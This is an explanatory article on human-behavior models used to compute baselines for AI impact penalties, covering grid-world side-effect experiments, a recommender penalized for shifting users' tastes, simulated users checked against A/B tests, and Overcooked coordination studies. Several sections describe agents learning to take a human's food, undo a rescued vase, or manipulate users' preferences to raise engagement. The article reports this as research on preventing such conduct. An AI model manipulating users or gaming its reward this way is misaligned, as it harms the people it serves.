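# Models of human behavior for simulating what people would have done

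## Why an impact penalty needs a forecast of human behavior

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward according to how far the world departs from a baseline, the course of events used for comparison. Researchers proposed it for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. That reward usually covers the task but not the things the designer wants left alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest route. The reward doesn't account for the vase, and nobody can list everything the agent shouldn't disturb. So the designer penalizes change in general, but lightly enough that the agent still makes the changes the task needs. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for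 Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes an earlier impact penalty and adjusts its weight while the agent runs.

In most places where an AI system might work, people change things too. To work out what the system changed, we have to estimate what those people would have done if it had acted differently or not at all. That estimate comes from a human model, a program that takes a situation and returns probabilities for what a person will do next.

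### Which changes are the robot's doing

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a kitchen counter. At six o'clock the counter holds a frying pan, two eggs and a loaf of bread. The robot puts the pan in a cupboard. At a quarter past six the resident comes in, makes toast from two slices of bread, and leaves. By half past six the pan is in the cupboard, the loaf is two slices shorter and the eggs are still there.

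The moved pan is clearly an effect of the robot's tidying, but it is harder to tell whether the uneaten eggs and missing bread are too. They are if the resident would have fried the eggs had the pan been in view, but not if the resident wanted toast all along. Inspecting the kitchen at half past six doesn't help, because it would look the same in either case.

Some vocabulary makes this precise. A *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the resident is standing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot has one, and one can describe the resident's behavior by another. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *rollout* is a trajectory made by running a policy forward in a simulator, each step feeding the next. In the 2018 paper, the agent's total reward at step t is

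r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, b is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state lies from the baseline state, and β sets how much that distance costs. One choice of d is relative reachability: take every possible state, work out how much harder it has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and average the losses. (Once somebody fries the eggs, every state with two whole eggs on the counter is out of reach, at least until the next trip to the shop.)

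### Three baselines

That leaves b. Write T∅ for one step of the world's own change while the robot does nothing, a shorthand from Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*. The standard choices are:

- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the robot began, bₜ = s₀.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now had the robot done nothing from the start, bₜ = T∅ᵗ(s₀), which means applying T∅ t times.
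- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now had the robot done nothing in place of its latest action, bₜ = T∅(sₜ₋₁).

The starting state is an attractive baseline because it requires no forecast of human behavior. But it penalizes the robot for the missing bread, and a robot could reduce that penalty by keeping the loaf away from the resident. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry human. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, it learned to take the human's food away and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior. With either inaction baseline, it left the sushi alone and scored close to 1.

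Inaction from the start has a different fault, since it can give the agent an incentive to undo its task. In another of their grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes each change only once. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline partly for that reason.

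Taken literally, though, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot puts the pan away at six o'clock, the eggs are unaffected at one minute past, and by the time the resident walks in, the pan is in the cupboard in the baseline too. The usual fix is to compare two *inaction rollouts*, which simulate the world with the robot idle, one starting from the state after its action and the other from the state in which it skipped the action. In the kitchen example, both rollouts cover the next quarter of an hour, including the resident walking in.

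This repair is still incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The paper recommends using inaction from the start as the baseline instead. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that doing nothing is not a safe default for an agent driving a car on a highway. The choice between the two inaction baselines remains open, but both contain T∅.

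### The resident inside the transition function

T∅ looks like physics: leave the robot idle and see what the world does. In a shared kitchen most of what the world does is the resident. Let P(s′ | s, a, h) be the probability that the kitchen passes from state s to state s′ when the robot does a and the resident does h, and let πᴴ(h | s) be the resident's policy. The robot controls only a, so from its side the kitchen changes according to

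T(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ πᴴ(h | s) · P(s′ | s, a, h)

and setting a to "do nothing" gives T∅. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this as an exact result. Fix everybody else's policy, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem with those policies folded into its transition function. The others become "part of the environment", as *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) puts it.

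If the resident would fry the eggs with probability 0.7 and make toast with probability 0.3 when the pan is on the counter, then the inaction baseline is a kitchen without eggs with probability 0.7. Physics explains why fried eggs don't come back, but the 0.7 comes from πᴴ. Anyone who computes an inaction baseline for this kitchen therefore uses a human model, even if they don't write it down.

The early experiments did use a forecast of human behavior. In the 2018 paper, a perfect simulator supplied the outcomes of doing nothing. The simulated human eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt, so the human policy was one line long and correct by construction. The 2020 paper estimated those outcomes from the agent's own experience of standing still, and assumed that the state stays the same wherever the agent had not yet tried standing still. That assumption is also a human model, in which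 the person never moves. It worked about as well as an exact baseline in those small grids, but it would do badly in the kitchen.

The formula also fits real residents imperfectly. People remember, so πᴴ may depend on what happened yesterday. Garrido-Merchán shows that the result still holds if the person's memory is added to the state, but the robot can't observe that memory and has to guess at it. If people keep adapting, the transition function changes over time. People also differ from one another, and in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), each set of human preferences gives the machine a different decision problem. "Doing nothing" is ambiguous too. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, a resident who expects the robot to tidy up may leave the pan out, so an idle robot and no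 robot at all are different baselines.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) formalizes effects like the uneaten eggs. It defines the part of an action's effect that occurs only through other agents' later choices, using the example of a clinician who responds to an AI system's decision. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) relates that part to the effect that occurs through the state of the world. The moved pan is a direct effect of the robot's action, while the eggs go uneaten entirely because of how the resident responds. A designer might want to penalize the robot for both effects or only for the moved pan, but even separating them requires a forecast of the resident's behavior.

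### Four kinds of human model

*Behavioral cloning* uses supervised learning on recorded human choices to train a model that predicts the probability of each action from a description of the situation. It needs many recordings from situations like those where the model will make predictions.

A *Boltzmann-rational* model takes a reward function and a set of options, and gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so people in the model mostly choose well but sometimes don't. It can work with few recorded choices if the reward function is about right.

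A *theory-of-mind network* infers an individual's goals or beliefs from their past behavior and current situation, then uses them to predict the next action. It must be trained on trajectories from many individuals, and it then needs a few observations of each new individual.

A *language-model simulator* takes a written description of a person and a situation and predicts what that person would say or do. Sampling it repeatedly turns single answers into probabilities. It can run without recordings of the task because it draws on the language model's training text, though designers often add records of the person to the prompt or train the model on them.

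### Testing one step, testing a whole evening

One test of a human model is next-action prediction. Show the model a real situation, ask for the next action, compare with what the person did, and move on to the next real situation. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model's likeliest action was the right one. *Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. Take two models of the resident, three possible suppers and three evenings:

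| Evening | What the resident did | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | fried the eggs | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | made toast | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Wednesday | ordered a pizza | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose both models gave the highest probability to the right supper on Monday and Tuesday but to the wrong one on Wednesday. Both have an accuracy of two out of three. With natural logarithms, model A's cross-entropy is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.07 and model B's is (0.51 + 0.51 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.65. A model that always gave each supper one chance in three would get 1.10, so model A is only slightly better than that. Cross-entropy matters more than accuracy for an impact penalty because the sum in the transition function uses all the probabilities, not just the highest.

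The other test compares whole rollouts. The model starts at six o'clock, each predicted action changes the simulated kitchen, and the model predicts the next action from the changed kitchen. The finished evening is then compared with real ones. This is closer to what the penalty needs, because the baseline is also a rollout. The two tests can give different results. Behavioral cloning trains a model to minimize cross-entropy on demonstrated actions, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low cross-entropy on held-out data still has to be checked against full runs of the task.

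*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows that local and whole-day scores can differ widely. The researchers filmed a shared office for a working week and sorted what people did into six activities, such as using a computer, talking or having a meal. They then used language models to simulate five of the regular occupants over eight-hour days. Simulators given a written description of the person matched the real share of time per activity rather poorly, with a divergence of about 0.2 (0 is a perfect match). When the researchers instead drew each next activity from the person's recorded habits (what usually follows what, and what is usual at that hour), the divergence fell to 0.01, and the match on which activity follows which improved about threefold.

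Those better-matched days were still odd. Real occupants switched activity about 27 times a day. The habit-based simulators made 32 to 38 more switches than that, and the description-based ones made 11 to 15 fewer. The habit-based days were also far too similar to one another. The study covered only five people in one office, and the habits came from the same recordings used to score the simulators, which makes the good results look better than they should but doesn't explain the bad ones.

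### Why small errors grow

Rollouts are difficult partly because errors compound. Suppose a model predicts the resident's next action correctly 95% of the time, and an evening has 50 steps. The chance of getting the entire path right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% accuracy per step, it is about 61%. Simulations can also run much longer than an evening. *E2SIM* (2026) generates 60 days for ten people at six time slots a day, or 360 steps per person. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of getting all 360 steps right for one person is about one in a hundred million.

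Matching the exact path is a stricter standard than a penalty requires. It rarely matters which slice the simulated resident butters first, and since a person might start with either, even a perfect model would often get the order wrong. But the arithmetic also understates the problem in one way, because it leaves out what happens after the first mistake, which is often worse. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the resident puts the eggs in the oven. The simulated kitchen is now in a state that appears in no recording, and the model has to predict what a person would do next there. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. *Compounding error* is the growth of small one-step mistakes over a rollout, as each leads to states where the model is less accurate. Next-action testing can't reveal compounding error, because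 the tester returns the model to the real path after every mistake.

How fast the error grows depends on the setting. For discrete actions, it grows at most with the square of the number of steps, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that it grows exponentially in some problems with continuous actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that, under suitable conditions, it does not grow at all for models trained on the logarithmic loss.

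In practice, designers often keep rollouts short. *ShopMind* (2026), a simulator of online shoppers, picks each action after imagining what the shopper would do next. On logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, imagining two steps ahead clearly beat imagining none, mainly on scores for whole sequences. Going further added little and made several scores slightly worse, which the paper tentatively attributes to accumulated simulation error. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies another option, imitators that abstain when the world no longer behaves as it did in training. Abstaining works better for controlling a robot arm than for computing a baseline, since an impact penalty needs some number for the evening even when the human model's predictions are unreliable.

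### The evening that never happened

Nobody can check the baseline itself. The robot put the pan away that evening, so we can't compare the rollout with a recording of what the same resident, equally hungry, would have done if the pan had been on the counter. For any one person at one time, only one of the possible outcomes occurs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

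So every test of the human model is indirect. One can score it on evenings that did happen and assume that the evening that didn't happen resembles them, but recordings from a kitchen with a busy robot may include few evenings when the robot was idle. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues point out that activity records from their office don't show why people acted as they did, so a simulator that fits the records may fail once conditions change.

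One can also toss a coin each evening to decide whether the robot tidies, and compare the two sets of evenings. This is a much better test, because it measures the average effect of tidying without any human model, and the model's rollouts should then reproduce that average. But effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Perhaps on ten evenings a year the resident skips eggs because the pan is missing, and on ten others fries some because the counter is clear. The coin tosses would show an average effect of about zero, and a model could match that average while getting all twenty evenings wrong.

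## A recommender system penalized for changing its users' tastes

In a simulation, an experimenter can run the same person through the same hours twice and see what they would have done otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* to test a complete impact penalty whose baseline comes from a learned human model.

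The AI agent in the study is a recommender system, a program that picks which videos, posts or products each user sees. Its reward is engagement, such as clicks. Some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because there is more content to match them. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long period can therefore get more of them by first changing what its users like, even if nobody intended it to. The reward leaves out users' tastes, much as it left out the vase in the earlier example.

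### How the simulated users choose and change

At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, a list of items, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues represent each item x and each taste u as an arrow of length one in a plane, so both are directions between 0° and 360°. The engagement from an item is xᵀu, the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if the item matches the taste exactly, 0 at a right angle and −1 if it is the exact opposite. The choice model is

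P(xₜ = x | sₜ, uₜ) ∝ P(sₜ = x) · exp(β · xᵀuₜ)

where P(sₜ = x) is the share of the slate that consists of items of kind x. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule, weighted by what is on offer. The number β sets how reliably users pick what they like. Suppose half the slate matches a user's taste and the other half is at a right angle to it. With β = 1 the user picks a matching item 73% of the time, and with β = 4 it is 98%.

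In the experiment, β depends on the user's taste. It has one peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°, so users whose taste is near 270° choose most predictably and yield the most engagement. All users' tastes start near 130°. The researchers chose this setup to give the recommender an incentive to manipulate users.

Users' tastes change by a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. After seeing a slate, users expect future slates to contain more of whatever was most common in it. They then tend to move toward tastes that would make those slates more enjoyable. So a user who sees a lot of 270° content gradually comes to like it.

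### Learning the drift from logs

A company running a recommender can't see tastes or the rule by which they drift. It has logs of slates and choices, so the human model had to learn from those alone. The researchers generated 10,000 logs of ten steps each, and used 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Their model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It reads a user's history and returns probabilities for the user's next taste, which the choice model then turns into probabilities for the next item:

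P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σᵤ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history)

This is behavioral cloning with a middle layer that represents taste. The training data don't include users' true tastes, so that layer gets its meaning entirely from the choice model, which the designer has to supply. Even with that model, different beliefs about a user's taste can imply the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it caused no trouble in their experiments.

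To forecast a new recommender's effects, the researchers ran many simulations in which the recommender picked the slates and the human model made the choices, then averaged the predicted tastes.

Computing the penalty is harder because it requires estimating what this particular user's taste would be by now if they had used a different recommender from the start. A second network estimates the user's starting taste from all their later behavior, and a third uses that estimate to predict how their taste would have developed under the other recommender. In the kitchen example, this would mean estimating how hungry the resident was at six o'clock from what they did afterwards, then simulating the evening again with the pan on the counter.

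The other recommender is one the designer considers safe. Carroll and colleagues chose a random one, whose slates mirror all the available content. Because these slates never change, the researchers could train the network to predict the baseline taste at any step without simulating the choices in between. That avoids much of the compounding error described earlier, but it wouldn't work for a safe recommender that responds to its users.

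### The penalty

Let π be the recommender in training, xₜ the item the user picks under it, and uₜ^π the user's taste under it. Let uₜ^safe be the taste the same user would have had under the safe recommender. The penalty is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σₜ E[ xₜᵀuₜ^π − xₜᵀuₜ^safe ]

At each step, the penalty is the difference between how well the chosen item suits the user's actual taste and how well it would have suited their baseline taste. Suppose a user's taste would have drifted to 80°, but the recommender has moved it to 270° and now shows them 270° items. The item's fit is 1 with their actual taste and cos 190°, or −0.98, with their baseline taste, so the penalty for that step is 1.98.

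The study uses two baselines at once: the user's starting taste u₀, and the taste u^rnd they would have had under the random recommender. These correspond to the starting-state and inaction baselines of the previous section. The recommender maximizes

Σₜ E[ xₜᵀuₜ^π ] − ν₁ · D(u^π, u₀) − ν₂ · D(u^π, u^rnd)

Because D itself contains the engagement term, this can be rearranged into a weighted sum of three scores for the same items, based on the user's actual taste, their starting taste, and the taste they would have had under the random recommender. The researchers weighted the three scores equally, which amounts to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

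D can be negative and depends on the items as well as the tastes, so it isn't really a distance, though the paper calls it one. If a user's taste has moved a long way but they keep picking items that would have suited their baseline taste equally well, the penalty is zero.

The recommender then trains by reinforcement learning inside the human model, which supplies both the simulated clicks and the penalty.

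### What the penalty achieved

On the held-out logs, the human model predicted users' next tastes and choices about as well as exact inference with the true drift rule, which is the best possible. It still predicted well when the choice model was somewhat wrong, though larger errors made it worse. When the researchers used it to simulate 1,000 users under the random recommender, the simulated users' tastes drifted much as the true users' did. Its estimates of what a particular user's taste would have been under that recommender were somewhat less accurate. This test was also fairly easy, because half the logs came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time.

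The table gives total scores per user, all computed with the true drift rule. A *myopic* recommender maximizes only the next step's reward, while the others plan ahead. The last column, the second minus the third, is D against the random recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by taste under random recommender | Penalty D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic, no penalty, trained on true users | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
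| Planning, no penalty, trained on true users | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Planning, with penalty, trained on true users | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |
| Planning, no penalty, trained in the human model | 6.40 | −1.83 | 8.23 |
| Planning, with penalty, trained in the human model | 5.48 | 4.43 | 1.05 |

Under the random recommender, tastes drifted mostly toward 80°. The planning recommender without a penalty moved them to the other side of the circle, where engagement was highest. The myopic recommender moved them the same way, but less. With the penalty, D fell by 92% and engagement by 30% for the recommender trained on true users. For the one trained in the human model, the realistic case, D fell by 87% and engagement by 14%. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on clicks might not consider 30% slight.

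The human model measured the penalty less accurately than these results suggest. For the planning recommender trained on true users without a penalty, the true D was 8.58, but the human model estimated about 3.5. For its penalized counterpart, the true D was 0.71 and the estimate was about 1.5. So the model understated the large shift by more than half and overstated the small one. One plausible reason is distribution shift, since a manipulative recommender takes users through histories that are rare in the logs. The estimates were still lower for both penalized recommenders than for both unpenalized ones, and that was enough for training to work here.

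All the users in this study were simulated, including the "true" ones. The results show that the mechanism works when the human model fits the people it describes. They don't show how accurately such a model would forecast real people, whose tastes probably depend on much more than what they expect to see next. Researchers couldn't simply repeat the test on real users, because they can't observe those users' true tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking the model's predictions of behavior instead.

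### Who decides which recommender is safe

The random recommender stands in for the ideal case, in which users' tastes change as they choose freely among all available content. In the experiment, content was spread evenly around the circle, so a random slate favored no taste. Real catalogues are uneven, so a random sample of everything on a video site would also shift viewers' tastes in some direction, and calling that shift safe is a value judgment.

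*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some users welcome changes to their tastes. Suppose someone joins a music service hoping to learn to like jazz. If the service succeeds, it is penalized. On this view, telling welcome shifts from unwelcome ones requires learning people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about what to prefer.

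Carroll and colleagues concede that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on harmless changes. They defend the weighted sum of several imperfect measures as "hedging our bets", and point out that training on engagement alone also assigns a value to changed tastes, namely zero. The last point seems right, and it means that no designer can avoid deciding how to value changed tastes, but it doesn't make the random recommender a good choice.

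Three of the four researchers were more critical of their own baseline in a later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). It compares eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences can change. Each either led to undesirable influence in some example or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. One of the eight judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the AI, and the paper lists the 2022 study as an implicit case of it. Under this objective, the AI does not try to help people improve on the course they would have taken without it.

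It can also fail to prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI he never pursues this and goes on wanting it. Judged by that natural preference, the best an AI can do is to urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he has started. The AI has then changed his preferences completely while scoring perfectly against the baseline. The 2022 penalty has the same weakness, because D judges items by baseline tastes and doesn't measure how far tastes have moved. (Its objective also counts the user's actual taste, which would soften the effect.)

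The 2024 paper also considers forbidding any departure from the natural course. This rules out influence, but in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. Another proposal allows influence only if the person would prefer the result to the AI's inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. This protects Derek, but it can also leave inaction as the AI's only option.

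### Simulated users against real ones

Simulation is still the main way to study a recommender's long-term effects when live experiments aren't feasible, according to *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026). The simulated users are now often language models. Researchers have begun to compare them with real people, though mostly on clicks, ratings and purchases, which are easier to observe than changes in taste. The most useful comparisons involve *A/B tests*, in which a company randomly splits its users between two versions of a product, like the coin toss in the kitchen example but on a much larger scale.

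In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested simulators on 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 real users of a large Asian shopping site, both on the next action and in full rollouts. They also took a real A/B test of two ways of ranking products, repeated it with 10,000 simulated users, and divided the simulated change in click rate by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1. Their own simulator, a small language model trained on the site's logs, scored 0.71. Four other simulators trained for the task scored between 0.02 and 0.30. Two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the change, scoring 1.58 and 2.15 respectively.

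Next-action accuracy did little to reveal this. One of the four, Customer-R1, predicted the next action correctly 31% of the time (averaged over action types, excluding scrolling), compared with 32% for the best simulator. Its overall click rate in single-session rollouts was the second closest to the real one, but it reproduced only 19% of the effect of changing the ranking. An impact penalty depends on this kind of difference between two policies, so a penalty on changed click rates would have been about a fifth of the right size if computed with Customer-R1, and more than twice the right size if computed with GPT-6-Luna. These results come from a single A/B test, and another might rank the simulators differently.

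The simulator that scored 0.02 uses a method from *AlignUSER* (2026), which reports a positive correlation between its simulated A/B results and real ones. These findings can both be true, because Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the method on a small model of their own choosing, and in any case a correlation can be high even if every simulated effect is far too small. A high correlation may be enough for choosing between two feeds, but calculating a penalty also requires the size of the effect.

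In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users a daily schedule, with places, moods and budgets, to give them a reason to look for something. When the real person had interacted with half of the films on a list, the simulated user sorted 82% of them correctly. When the person had interacted with only one film in ten, the simulated user found 38% of those films. The paper reports that tuning a recommender on these simulated users improved engagement among real ones, so a simulator can be useful for tuning even if it misses much of what an individual likes.

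In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) compared simulations with many more real tests, 67 past trials of marketing material at a large online shop. They matched each simulated customer to a real one and showed the simulated customer both versions. The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the typical real effect. The simulator got the direction right in 70% of the tests, but always guessing "positive" would have been right in 57%, and they estimate that rerunning a real test would reproduce its direction only 69% of the time. They conclude that the 70% isn't clear evidence that the simulator had any ability to predict direction.

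Their correction for size could be applied to an impact penalty. They ran the simulator on the period before each test, when real outcomes were already known, and fitted a function from simulated behavior to real behavior. Applying that function to the test period cut the squared error about 77-fold on 16 of the tests. Most of the true effects were small, so any method that shrinks the estimates would have achieved some of this reduction.

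However, a model could fit clicks better without measuring taste better. Designers of simulated users commonly set a user's preferences separately from their activity, or how long they tend to browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that during simulation the activity setting also changes the user's apparent preferences, which distorts evaluations based on the user's satisfaction. A penalty computed from such users could punish a recommender for an apparent change in taste that comes from the activity setting.

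## Overcooked: a cloned human against self-play partners

A video game can record every action of every player, whereas shopping logs capture little of what a shopper does between clicks and purchases. Researchers can therefore build a human model from game recordings and then test it on real people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They compared a clone of human players with the human model implicit in *self-play*, where an agent trains with copies of itself, which amounts to assuming that people will play as it does. More than 700 papers have since used the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

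### The game

Two chefs work in a small kitchen drawn as a grid. At each step, each chef takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay, or "interact" with the tile in front, which can mean picking up an onion, putting it in a pot or setting it on a counter. A soup takes three onions and 20 steps of cooking. One of the chefs then has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. A test game lasts 400 steps, about a minute of play. There are five layouts:

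- *Cramped Room*: the chefs share a tight space and easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages*: one chef is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup.
- *Coordination Ring*: the chefs travel between opposite corners and have to avoid blocking each other.
- *Forced Coordination*: neither chef can make and serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit*: the efficient strategy, which isn't obvious, is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

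### How to clone a cook

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. After dropping incomplete and very poor games, they had about 16 per layout, with the fewest, 12, in Forced Coordination. Each game gives one recording per player, so a layout yields roughly 36,000 examples of a situation and the action someone took in it.

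That is a small dataset for a neural network. To help the clone cope with unfamiliar situations, the researchers described each state by 64 hand-made features instead of the whole grid. Most of these give the position, relative to the player, of something useful: the partner, the nearest onion, dish or soup, the serving area, and the nearest pot at each stage from empty to ready. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units turns the features into a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy on the recorded actions, with 15% of the data held back for validation. (Researchers have since cloned players of larger games too, Minecraft among them.)

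The finished clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over. So the researchers added a rule by hand that makes a clone take a random action if it has been stuck in the same position for three steps. They report that the rule otherwise had little effect on the clones' behavior.

They also split the recordings in half and trained a separate clone on each half. They used one clone as the human model for training an AI partner, and the other, which they called the proxy human, in place of a real person in simulated tests. The AI partner was therefore tested with a clone it hadn't trained with, though both clones came from the same group of players and the same method.

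The researchers removed games that scored below roughly what one person could have earned alone, so the remaining recordings probably include few people stuck with a useless partner. That would matter to anyone computing an inaction baseline, which in this kitchen is a game where the AI chef stands still. A clone trained on the remaining games would have to extrapolate to predict what a person does in that game.

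### Self-play as a human model

A self-play agent learns without human data, by playing both chefs. It doesn't need an explicit forecast of its partner, but the strategy it learns is the best one only if the partner behaves as it does. We can therefore treat the agent as a model of a person, who would take each action in a given state with the same probability as the agent. Carroll and colleagues also tried *population-based training*, in which several agents (three, here) train with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Those agents learn strategies suited to partners from their own small group.

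Self-play had already produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against people in training. The paper explains why wrongly predicting an opponent's play does little harm in competitive games. In its small example, an AI moves right because it expects a perfect opponent to hold it to 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the AI gets 7.

In the matching *common-payoff game*, both players receive the same score. The AI moves left because a partner who then makes the best move will bring them both 8 points. The partner makes the other move and they get 1, the worst result in the game. Let p be the probability that the partner makes the good move. Moving left is worth

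8p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + 7p

on average. Suppose, for illustration, that moving right guaranteed 4 points. Then moving left would be the better choice only if p were above 3/7, or about 0.43. A self-play agent in effect sets p to 1, so it moves left however often people get this wrong.

The same failure happens in Overcooked. In one of the paper's examples, a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the person to turn back for the onion and for the AI to deliver the soup. Most people would grab a dish instead. An AI that expects the person to follow the best plan also goes for a dish, so nobody adds the onion.

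To train an agent for people instead, the researchers made the clone the second chef and treated its choices as part of the environment, just as the resident was included in the kitchen's transition function earlier. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. In most layouts it first practiced in self-play, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do all the work.

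### Predicting what real people did next

Carroll and colleagues later had people play with the trained agents, and used those games to score how well each human model predicted people's next actions. The self-play and population-trained agents did poorly. The two clones did decently, though they predicted real people much less well than they predicted each other.

The gap in cross-entropy looked smaller than it was because the researchers raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001. They did this because the self-play agents often gave almost no probability to what the person did, and a probability of zero would make the cross-entropy infinite. The floor limits the loss on any one action to −ln 0.001, or 6.9, compared with ln 6, or 1.8, for guessing evenly among the six actions. It helped the self-play and population-trained agents most, because they most often gave very low probability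 to the action the person took.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) repeated the comparison on the original recordings of people playing with people. In all three layouts it used, neither self-play nor a standard Boltzmann-rational model was more accurate than random guessing, while a clone was much more accurate.

That paper also found a problem with the score itself. Most of the recorded actions are "stay", because the game runs faster than people press keys. Suppose people stay 55% of the time, and a model gives "stay" a probability of 0.55 in every state and 0.09 to each of the other five actions. Its cross-entropy is

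−0.55 · ln 0.55 − 0.45 · ln 0.09 = 1.41

which is clearly better than 1.79 for even guessing, and its accuracy is 55%. Yet this model knows nothing about cooking. Leaving out the "stay" actions made the Boltzmann-rational model look better, but the clone was still ahead of it.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, found that clones with almost identical cross-entropies can earn very different scores in a rollout. They recorded a simulated human, a program partly fitted to real play, in 40 different kitchens. Their clones had to read the full grid because it is hard to design features by hand that suit every kitchen. An ordinary clone trained on these recordings earned zero points in all five test kitchens because it did some of the early tasks and then got stuck. Other clones, which started from the weights of a self-play agent and then trained on the same recordings,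 earned far more, much closer to the simulated human's score. The ordinary clone had achieved its good cross-entropy mostly by giving too much probability to waiting.

An impact penalty based on the ordinary clone would count every soup served in the real kitchen as a change the AI had made, even those the person would have cooked anyway, because nobody ever serves a soup in the clone's rollouts. The clone's cross-entropy would not reveal this problem. The result also supports a better use of self-play than the one in 2019. Self-play produces a bad finished model of people, but a useful starting point when recordings are scarce, because people cook more like an expert than like a random program.

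### The study with 60 people

In simulation, self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy human. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy, though not as well as one trained with the proxy itself. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people to test whether this held with real users. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained.

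The clone-trained agent outscored both other agents in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant overall effect on score, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the agent trained with population-based training (p < .01). In some cases, a person paired with the clone-trained agent outscored pairs of people.

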